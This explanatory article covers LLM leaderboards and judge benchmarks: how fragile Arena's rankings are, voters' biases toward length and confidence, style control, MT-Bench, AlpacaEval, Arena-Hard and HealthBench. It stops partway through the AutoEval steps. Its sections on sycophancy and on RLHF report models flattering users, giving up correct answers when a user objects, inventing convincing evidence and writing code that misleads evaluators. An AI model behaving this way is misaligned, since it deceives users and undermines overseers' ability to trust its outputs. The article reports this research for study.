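### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues examined how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the scores. Refitting confirms any change they report, but the search can miss others, so finding none does not prove that a ranking is robust.

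Deleting two votes from an early public release of 57,477 Arena votes swapped first and second place. The two leaders were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In each deleted battle, one of these two models had lost to a much weaker open model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 answer in both cases. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

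Upsets have a large effect because a vote moves a score roughly in proportion to how surprising it is. A chatbot with a 91% chance of winning loses almost twice as many points from a defeat as it would against an equal opponent. A careless vote therefore distorts the ratings most when the two chatbots are far apart in rating.

MT-Bench was much more robust. Changing first place from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MT-Bench uses expert voters and questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. Expert voters probably don't fully explain the difference, since the version with an LLM judge was also fairly robust, at 40 of 2,400 votes. MT-Bench also compared only six models, and its top two came from different companies, whereas Arena's were two versions of the same model. A wider gap between the top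 two would make first place harder to change even if the votes were no better.

One objection to the study is that when two leading models are almost equally good, their order is close to chance, so two votes can easily decide it. Huang and colleagues also name narrow margins as a cause, and they found the same fragility in professional basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Another objection is that votes are not lost in the most damaging way possible in practice. When the researchers deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97.

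The reply explains the figure of two votes, but not all of the fragility. After removing every battle involving the second-placed model, the researchers had to delete 38 more votes to change the leader. When they also removed the models in third to fifth place, they had to delete 63, still only about 0.1% of the original data. Basing ranks on overlapping intervals helped but did not solve the problem, since deleting 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

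Those intervals also assume that each vote is an independent draw from a single population. On Arena, the same person can vote many times, and similar people may ask similar questions, so thousands of votes can contain less information than the same number of independent votes. In that case, the published intervals are too narrow. The deletion test is a useful additional check because it doesn't rely on this assumption.

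The study's dataset is small by Arena's current standards, but new models still reach the top with few votes. The leader in the table above had 4,273 votes and was four points ahead. By a rough calculation that ignores ties and weighting, deleting about 50 of its wins in evenly matched battles would erase that lead. A lead of a few points, which developers like to announce, is therefore weak evidence that the first model is better than the second, though this doesn't suggest that a model 100 points behind is really the best.

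### What a rating permits

An Arena score measures relative preference. A higher score indicates that one chatbot's answers won more often than another's with the voters, prompts and opponents in that ranking. Scores from different rankings are not comparable. In sample results that LMArena published with its ranking software, based on a public dataset of about 140,000 battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points. Leaders on the main board now have more than 1,500. Much of that difference could come from where each ranking fixes its scale.

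The scale also has no zero point. On a board that fixes Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114, a score of 1,514 would mean that a chatbot should beat Mixtral in ten battles out of eleven, but it would not measure how good either chatbot's answers are. If every chatbot got worse in a way that left users' choices between them unchanged, the scores would stay the same.

Arena voters can mark both answers as bad, which judges the answers' quality rather than stating a preference between them. But the Bradley-Terry fit that Huang and colleagues describe allows only a win, a loss or a tie, so this vote can count only as a tie, the same as a tie between two excellent answers. The leaderboard therefore has no score that marks the level at which a chatbot becomes helpful.

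## What human voters reward

Arena's voters choose between two answers without having to explain why. Researchers infer voters' reasons by comparing votes with expert judgments and measuring what the winning answers have in common. This evidence suggests that voters reward accuracy when they can recognize it, but also length, warmth, confidence and agreement with their own views.

### Voters and experts

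Arena's two fact-checking experts agreed with ordinary voters in 73% to 83% of sampled battles, but how often they agreed with each other depended on the models being compared. *Chatbot Arena* reports that they agreed on 89.8% of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, but on only 79.4% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a stronger model than Llama-2-13B. Both experts usually chose GPT-4-Turbo, so they would have agreed by chance about 79% of the time on the first pair and 76% on the second. Corrected for chance, their agreement was roughly 0.5 out of 1 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second, where the models were closer in quality and one expert's choice was little help in predicting the other's.

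The experts also saw a larger gap between the models than the voters did. GPT-4-Turbo won 76% of users' votes against GPT-3.5-Turbo, but an average of 86% of the experts' judgments. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to leads of about 200 and 315 points. Voters who miss factual errors can therefore make a weaker model look closer to a stronger one than it is.

Two voters who both overlook the legal mistake in the tenant's letter will agree with each other, so agreement doesn't prove that either rater is right. Experts who look up the law are less likely to miss the mistake, but many prompts have no correct answer to look up. On those prompts, agreement among experts shows only that they have similar tastes.

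### Stable preferences, rising standards

Voters' standards can also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only battles between unchanged models, such as dated versions that the developer does not update. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who marked both answers as bad rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose in each of fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

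Voters' choices between models were much steadier. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. This supports Arena's decision to rank models by comparing them. It also means that a "both are bad" vote from 2023 does not imply the same quality as one from 2024.

The increase also appeared among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, which suggests that it did not come only from new, harsher visitors. However, the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people may share. Harder prompts are another possible cause. The increase remained after the researchers adjusted for language, subject and difficulty, but their data did not include the prompts themselves, so the adjustment may have missed some of the change in difficulty.

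### Length, formatting and style control

In August 2024, Arena's operators tried to separate how an answer looks from what it contains. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, and SEAL Showdown uses a similar adjustment. AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, had already corrected for length in a similar way.

Style control adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the software divides the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The software then rescales these differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between answers.

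The regression estimates the strengths of the chatbots and the effects of the features together:

ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a chatbot's strength, each *z* is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ is that feature's coefficient. Because every chatbot has its own β, a chatbot's general success does not count as an effect of its usual length. The γ for length depends on whether a chatbot wins more often when its answer is longer, relative to its opponent's, than it usually is.

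In LMSYS's regression, the coefficient for length was 0.249. In an otherwise even battle, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 Arena points. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, equivalent to about five, four and three points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain them.

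The adjusted ranking uses only the β values. Suppose two chatbots split their battles against each other evenly, but the first usually writes answers one standard deviation longer. Their raw scores are equal, but the first chatbot's adjusted score is 43 points lower. The adjusted score estimates how it would do without its length advantage, assuming its answers would otherwise be equally good.

The table shows how the adjustment changed some models' ranks, including on Arena's harder prompts. Several models can share a rank.

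| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked alongside much larger ones partly because of how they presented their answers. But the leader ranked first on both lists, so style did not explain its success.

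### Newer votes on presentation

Presentation still matters with recent models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined about 137,000 French-language votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena, covering 116 models. They measured only the text users could see when they voted, and left out ties.

Of the five formatting features the researchers tested, bold text had the strongest link with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, or 11% higher after adjusting for length and language. An 11% increase in odds would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Greater length was associated with 8% higher odds. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, a stronger link than for length or the adjusted figure for bold text, perhaps because it is a sign of better writing or less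 repetition. These figures are not directly comparable with Arena's coefficients because the two methods measure differences between answers differently.

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. With all the adjustments, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Yet the additional adjustments for length and language raised the share of votes that the statistical model predicted correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Presentation is a poor guide to how any one person will vote, but it still affects rank because heavy formatting gives a chatbot a small advantage over many battles, and many chatbots have similar ratings.

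Other data also show a preference for longer answers, but its size varies. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly linked to people's ratings than any other feature measured, at 5.6 rating points per standard deviation, compared with 1.9 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.1 points lower. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, and too much overlap for length alone to predict people's choices.

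### Emoji and tone

Arena later extended style control to emotional expression. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added controls for the number of emoji in a chatbot's reply and for the reply's tone, which a Google model sorted into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive".

Voters preferred enthusiasm to a neutral tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. According to Arena, a positive tone still helped when the regression controlled for emoji but not formatting. The win rates do not adjust for which models wrote the replies, so they would exaggerate the effect of tone if better models were also more cheerful.

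Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%. Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted an insult. If so, the right tone depends on the request, and a correction that assumes each tone has the same appeal for every prompt will be wrong for some.

Controlling for tone, emoji and formatting together lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Arena described the Llama model as customised "to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Emoji probably explain only a little of such differences, since one standard deviation more emoji raised the odds of winning by about 3% in the French votes.

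Voters like warmth, but not every kind of pleasantness. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human preferences and found that general arena votes, unlike the others, did not appear to favour politer answers. They also did little to encourage answers that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations. A high rank among arena voters is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is tactful or careful.

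### Confident wording that hides errors

Confidence can affect accuracy judgments even when people are looking for mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive in some cases, and cautious and uncertain in others. Paid crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

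| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The two groups' figures for assertive answers differ by 22 percentage points, which is too much to be chance. It is less certain that the assertive answers contained more errors than the cautious ones, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction and the difference comes down to seven or eight answers. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which may have affected their judgments.

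In an earlier experiment in the same study, crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But raters can agree because they miss the same errors. If these crowdworkers missed errors as often as those in the table, much of their agreement arose this way.

A separate group scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. More assertive answers also received higher scores, although good answers may simply sound more confident. The study's models are obsolete, but its main finding is about readers, who have probably changed less. The first answer's "rules vary from place to place" is useful to the tenant, but it may make her less likely to vote for that answer.

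### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

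No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most influential features, but people also preferred truthful answers. These preferences for agreement and truth conflict only when the user is wrong.

The researchers tested that conflict directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and a persuasive answer that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. A reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 rated the sycophantic answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

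The crowdworkers' task was hard because the researchers had selected the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic answers for each misconception, and the crowdworkers had no internet access. But they were judging someone else's mistaken belief, and a user who holds that belief may find a flattering answer harder to reject.

Models released after 2023 have also been sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for this reason in April 2025. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Versions trained only to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected. Every version trained further as an assistant did so at least some of the time. If the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as uncertain ones.

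This fits the theory that human votes encourage sycophancy but does not prove it. Assistants are also trained to imitate example conversations, which could teach the same habit. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before it was trained on a reward model. There is also little evidence about whether users notice sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found that researchers were not measuring how people perceive sycophantic answers. People who vote for such an answer could have been fooled by it, or they could have noticed the flattery and liked it.

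### When models train on approval

Developers also train models on human preferences, and these models can learn to exploit voters' weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to give answers that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly.

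In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. Evaluators recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it.

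| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made people approve of the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. Evaluators judged the answers little better than chance when the models had been trained on Arena votes, and worse than chance when the models had been trained on judgments of arguments.

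After training, the models' mistakes were harder to spot. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but could pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators made no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often.

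The time limit probably made the effect larger, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read carefully in three minutes. Arena sets no such limit, and its voters see a second answer that may expose a mistake in the first. However, the evaluators earned a bonus for being right, while Arena voters have no such incentive to check. The study used small models that are now outdated, so its error rates are not estimates for current chatbots. They do show that training on Arena votes can raise a model's approval without making it more accurate, so a higher rating after such training is not enough to show that the model has improved.

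### Is style a bias or part of a good answer?

Style control removes the effects of length and layout whether or not they help the user. Headings may help the tenant find what to do next, and a longer answer may mention a deadline that a shorter one leaves out. But an answer can also be long because it repeats itself. If longer answers win more often, the regression gives length the same positive coefficient whether they contain more information or only appear to. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

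Some evidence suggests that voters respond to more than appearance. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, answer length mattered more when the prompt was longer, as one would expect if detailed questions need detailed answers. Hosking and colleagues found that people's quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. The value of formatting also depends on the task. In *GeoArena* (2025), where people compared models' geographic reasoning, longer answers did much better, but headings and emphasis slightly reduced an answer's chances of winning.

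The French votes offer some support for the opposite view. Bold text was much less strongly linked to winning in conversations that lasted several turns, while the link between vocabulary and winning hardly changed. Readers notice bold text at once but have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so bold text may mainly affect first impressions. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different tastes or questions.

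Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings adjusted for style measured capability better. If style were mostly a distraction, the adjusted rankings should have agreed better with those benchmarks. This is a good reason not to treat an adjusted score as a chatbot's true ability. It is weaker evidence that style is part of quality, because tests with answer keys don't measure how clearly a chatbot explains its answers.

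A randomised experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could write versions of one answer with the same facts but different lengths or layouts, then randomly assign which versions voters see. If voters preferred the longer versions, they would be rewarding length itself. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

The experiment would also need to test what people could do with each version, because votes alone would not show whether the preferred one was more useful. One group of tenants could read an answer with headings and another the same answer in plain paragraphs, and both groups could then explain their rights and choose a next step. If the headings won votes and also led to fewer mistakes, they would be part of what made the answer helpful. If they won votes but did not affect the tenants' decisions, correcting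 for them would make the ranking a better measure of practical help but a worse measure of what people enjoy reading.

The result would probably vary with the feature and the task, so no single correction is likely to suit everyone who consults the rankings. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The raw ranking is more relevant to someone who will read a chatbot's answers as Arena displays them. A developer who plans to shorten the answers or have them read aloud has more reason to use the adjusted ranking, since many of the headings and bold passages that won votes will not reach the developer's users.

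## How a language model scores answers in place of people

Developers often use LLM judges to compare versions of a chatbot before release, because collecting human votes on each version would take too long. Most designers of judge-based benchmarks want to reproduce the ranking human voters would give, so they test their judges against human votes.

### One judgment from prompt to win rate

The judge model typically receives an instruction, a user's question and two answers labelled A and B. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tell the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. They ask it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order and length. The judge writes a short comparison and ends with a letter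 that stands for A, B or a tie.

These instructions conflict somewhat, because a more detailed answer is usually longer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict, so readers cannot tell from the verdict alone which mattered most.

The software then swaps the two answers and asks the judge again. In the tenant's case, if the judge picks the answer with the letter both times, the model that wrote it wins. If the judge changes its choice, the result counts as a tie. The second request guards against position bias. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it rated whichever came first as more detailed.

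Repeating this over many questions produces a win rate. If a model wins on 44 of 80 questions, ties on 16 and loses on 20, its win rate is 65%, counting each tie as half a win. On Arena's scale that would be a lead of about 108 points.

### Pairs, single grades, references and rubrics

Comparing every pair of models requires many more judgments as the number of models grows. Six models form 15 pairs, while 100 models form 4,950. One solution is to compare every model with the same baseline model. Another is single-answer grading, in which the judge reads one answer and gives it a score, such as 1 to 10.

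Grading answers one at a time takes less computation than comparing them in pairs, but it can miss small differences, and the grades may shift if the benchmark's operator changes the judge. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's single grades into choices between two answers and compared these with its direct choices. The two methods agreed 97% of the time when neither produced a tie, but only 70% when ties were included.

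For questions with a correct answer, the judge can also receive a reference answer. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 correctly calculated a total of $280 when it received only the question. When it had to judge two answers, one of which gave $295, it added the same three numbers and got $295.

Zheng and colleagues tested ways to stop GPT-4 from accepting wrong answers to maths questions. They used ten questions, and GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgments. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and then received that solution as a reference. Because the reference came from GPT-4 itself, this last method helps only with problems that GPT-4 can already solve.

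A rubric replaces the single reference answer with a list of criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and software adds up the points. Rubrics suit questions that have many acceptable answers but some clear requirements, such as telling a person with chest pain to seek urgent care.

### MT-Bench and its agreement with people

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, role-play, reasoning, maths and coding, and every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks the model to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks it to rewrite the post with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades. In the original results, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, scored 2.61.

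To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 chose the same answer as a person 85% of the time, while two people chose the same answer 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the order of the answers was swapped, which left 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people.

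GPT-4 can agree with people slightly more often than they agree with each other without judging better than they do. Suppose that for every question, 80% of people prefer the same one of two answers. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time, because both will be in the majority 64% of the time and both in the minority 4% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 80% of the time. That judge predicts people's choices well, but it also repeats any mistakes the majority makes.

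The agreement figures also depend on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on pairs of models with similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, so many of the comparisons were easy. Developers choosing between two versions of the same model can expect agreement closer to 70%.

When people disagreed with GPT-4's choice, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. These people found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed. But wrong explanations may also have persuaded them, as the trained models' wrong arguments persuaded people in the study by Wen and colleagues.

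MT-Bench can detect improvements that knowledge tests miss. Training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 high-quality conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a little training can teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Some of the gain was probably useful to people too, since a model without this training may repeat itself instead of answering. But a higher score from a judge like GPT-4 is not evidence that the model knows more.

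### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

AlpacaEval 2, the current version of AlpacaEval, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers chose the instructions to represent requests to an early chatbot called Alpaca. A version of GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition.

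A model could easily raise this score by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things: which models wrote the answers, how much the answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. For a model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the formula is

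P(judge prefers *m*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh((L_m − L_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x

The θ terms measure the models' general strength. L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The function tanh levels off for large values, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ values let difficulty affect each model differently.

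The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ_m is 0.5, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore difficulty, z is about −0.02 and the win rate is 49.5%, so the model appears almost equal to the baseline. Without the length term, z is −0.4 and the win rate is 40.1%.

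Arena's style control uses the same idea, but estimates one length coefficient for all chatbots. AlpacaEval fits a separate coefficient for each model, so adding a new model does not change the scores of the others. A developer could exploit the separate coefficient by cutting short every answer except the best ones. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate for full-length answers. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised their score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty for large length coefficients, which limited the score to 12.2%.

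The correction worked fairly well in ordinary use. When the baseline model was told to be concise or detailed, its win rate now varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's across 38 models increased from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for that increase was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

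Length still had some influence after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a small Llama model trained to follow length instructions had a corrected win rate of 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested. The formula estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long, but a model that writes to a different length may also include different information.

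### Arena-Hard and the search for difficult prompts

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) chose Arena-Hard's questions to reveal differences between strong models. They started with 200,000 prompts from Arena, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.

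Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. Game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored poorly, so the resulting 500 prompts are mostly technical problems. They represent programmers' questions much better than requests for personal advice, which are also a normal use of a chatbot.

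The judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. It first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per chatbot and costs about $20. Software then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results and converts each chatbot's strength into a win rate against the older GPT-4.

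To measure how well the benchmark distinguishes models, Li and colleagues calculated its separability, the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. They also measured its agreement with Arena on pairs that Arena's votes could separate. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark confidently ranks the models in the same order as Arena, −1 if it confidently reverses them and 0 if it cannot separate them. The table shows the averages for 20 leading models from April 2024.

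| Benchmark | Separability | Confident agreement with Arena | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.899 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.919 |
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.932 |

MT-Bench's correlation was almost as high as the others', although it could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Its two percentages imply that it almost never ranked two models with confidence in the opposite order from Arena. Usually it was too imprecise to show which of two models was better, and a developer choosing between similar versions needs to know that.

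Arena-Hard matched Arena's separability of 85.8% with far fewer prompts. But separability is a form of reliability, and selecting technical prompts may increase it by leaving out questions on which the models are closer or rank differently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

The paper's headline correlation is higher, at 98.6%, and comes from comparing Arena-Hard with Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts, with style control applied to both. This is a fair test of whether the judge agrees with people on similar questions after controlling for length and formatting. The 0.932 in the table is more relevant for predicting Arena's overall English ranking.

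The results also depended on the judge. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus lowered the correlation with Arena's English ranking from 0.932 to 0.770. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports that Claude was more lenient about small errors, especially in code and maths. On some programming questions, Claude chose the more instructive answer and GPT-4 Turbo the more practical one. Both are reasonable ways to judge helpfulness, but LMSYS considered GPT-4 Turbo's choices closer to the average user's.

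Using GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro together as judges raised the correlation to 0.965. Arena-Hard's second version, released in 2025, uses the newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges and adds creative-writing prompts.

### HealthBench and criteria written by doctors

In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), the judge scores each answer against a rubric instead of deciding which answer is better overall. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric, or set of criteria, for each of 5,000 health conversations, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. A language model had generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians listed, and the designers filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency before the physicians wrote the rubrics.

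The 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the answer follows instructions. TechRound reports that each criterion is worth up to ten points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and each conversation receives a score between 0 and 1.

The tenant's case shows how this could change a result. Suppose a housing lawyer has set the points in a rubric, and an answer can earn at most 20.

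| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Page with letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that landlords generally cannot charge for ordinary wear | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks where the tenant lives | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mentions that the rules vary | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Suggests a practical next step | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| States without checking that the landlord has broken the law | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| **Score** | **20** | **16 (0.80)** | **5 (0.25)** |

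The short answer easily wins under the rubric, although the tenant voted for the letter. The rubric also shows why, which a vote cannot do. But the result depends on how the lawyer assigned the points. If the next step were worth 20 points instead of 4, the letter would win. Two lawyers might disagree about how many points that step deserves, just as two voters might disagree about the answers.

HealthBench grades a subset of 3,671 conversations on 34 criteria that several physicians validated, so that the scores depend less on one person's opinion. These criteria cover critical behaviour, such as emergency referrals. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, who works on MedHELM, another set of medical tests, described physician-written criteria as "a very good way to do such evaluations".

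A rubric narrows the judge's task, but the judge can still misread an answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-4.1, as a grader and found that its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as much as doctors' grades agreed with one another.

OpenAI also reported that by April 2025 its models' answers scored higher than doctors' answers. This may be partly because the models wrote more, since a longer answer has more chances to include each point the criteria require. The result does not show that patients would do better with the models' advice.

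### AutoEval and votes from a reward model

Arena's AutoEval scores, which its *Product Changelog* dates to 30 July 2026, come from a reward model rather than a general-purpose chatbot prompted to judge answers. Arena trained the model on millions of its users' votes. The model scores one answer at a time and gives no explanation.

AutoEval rates a new chatbot in four steps:

1. Arena takes a sample of real prompts and answers from its live battles.
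2. The new chatbot answers the same prompts, and its answers replace one side of each battle.
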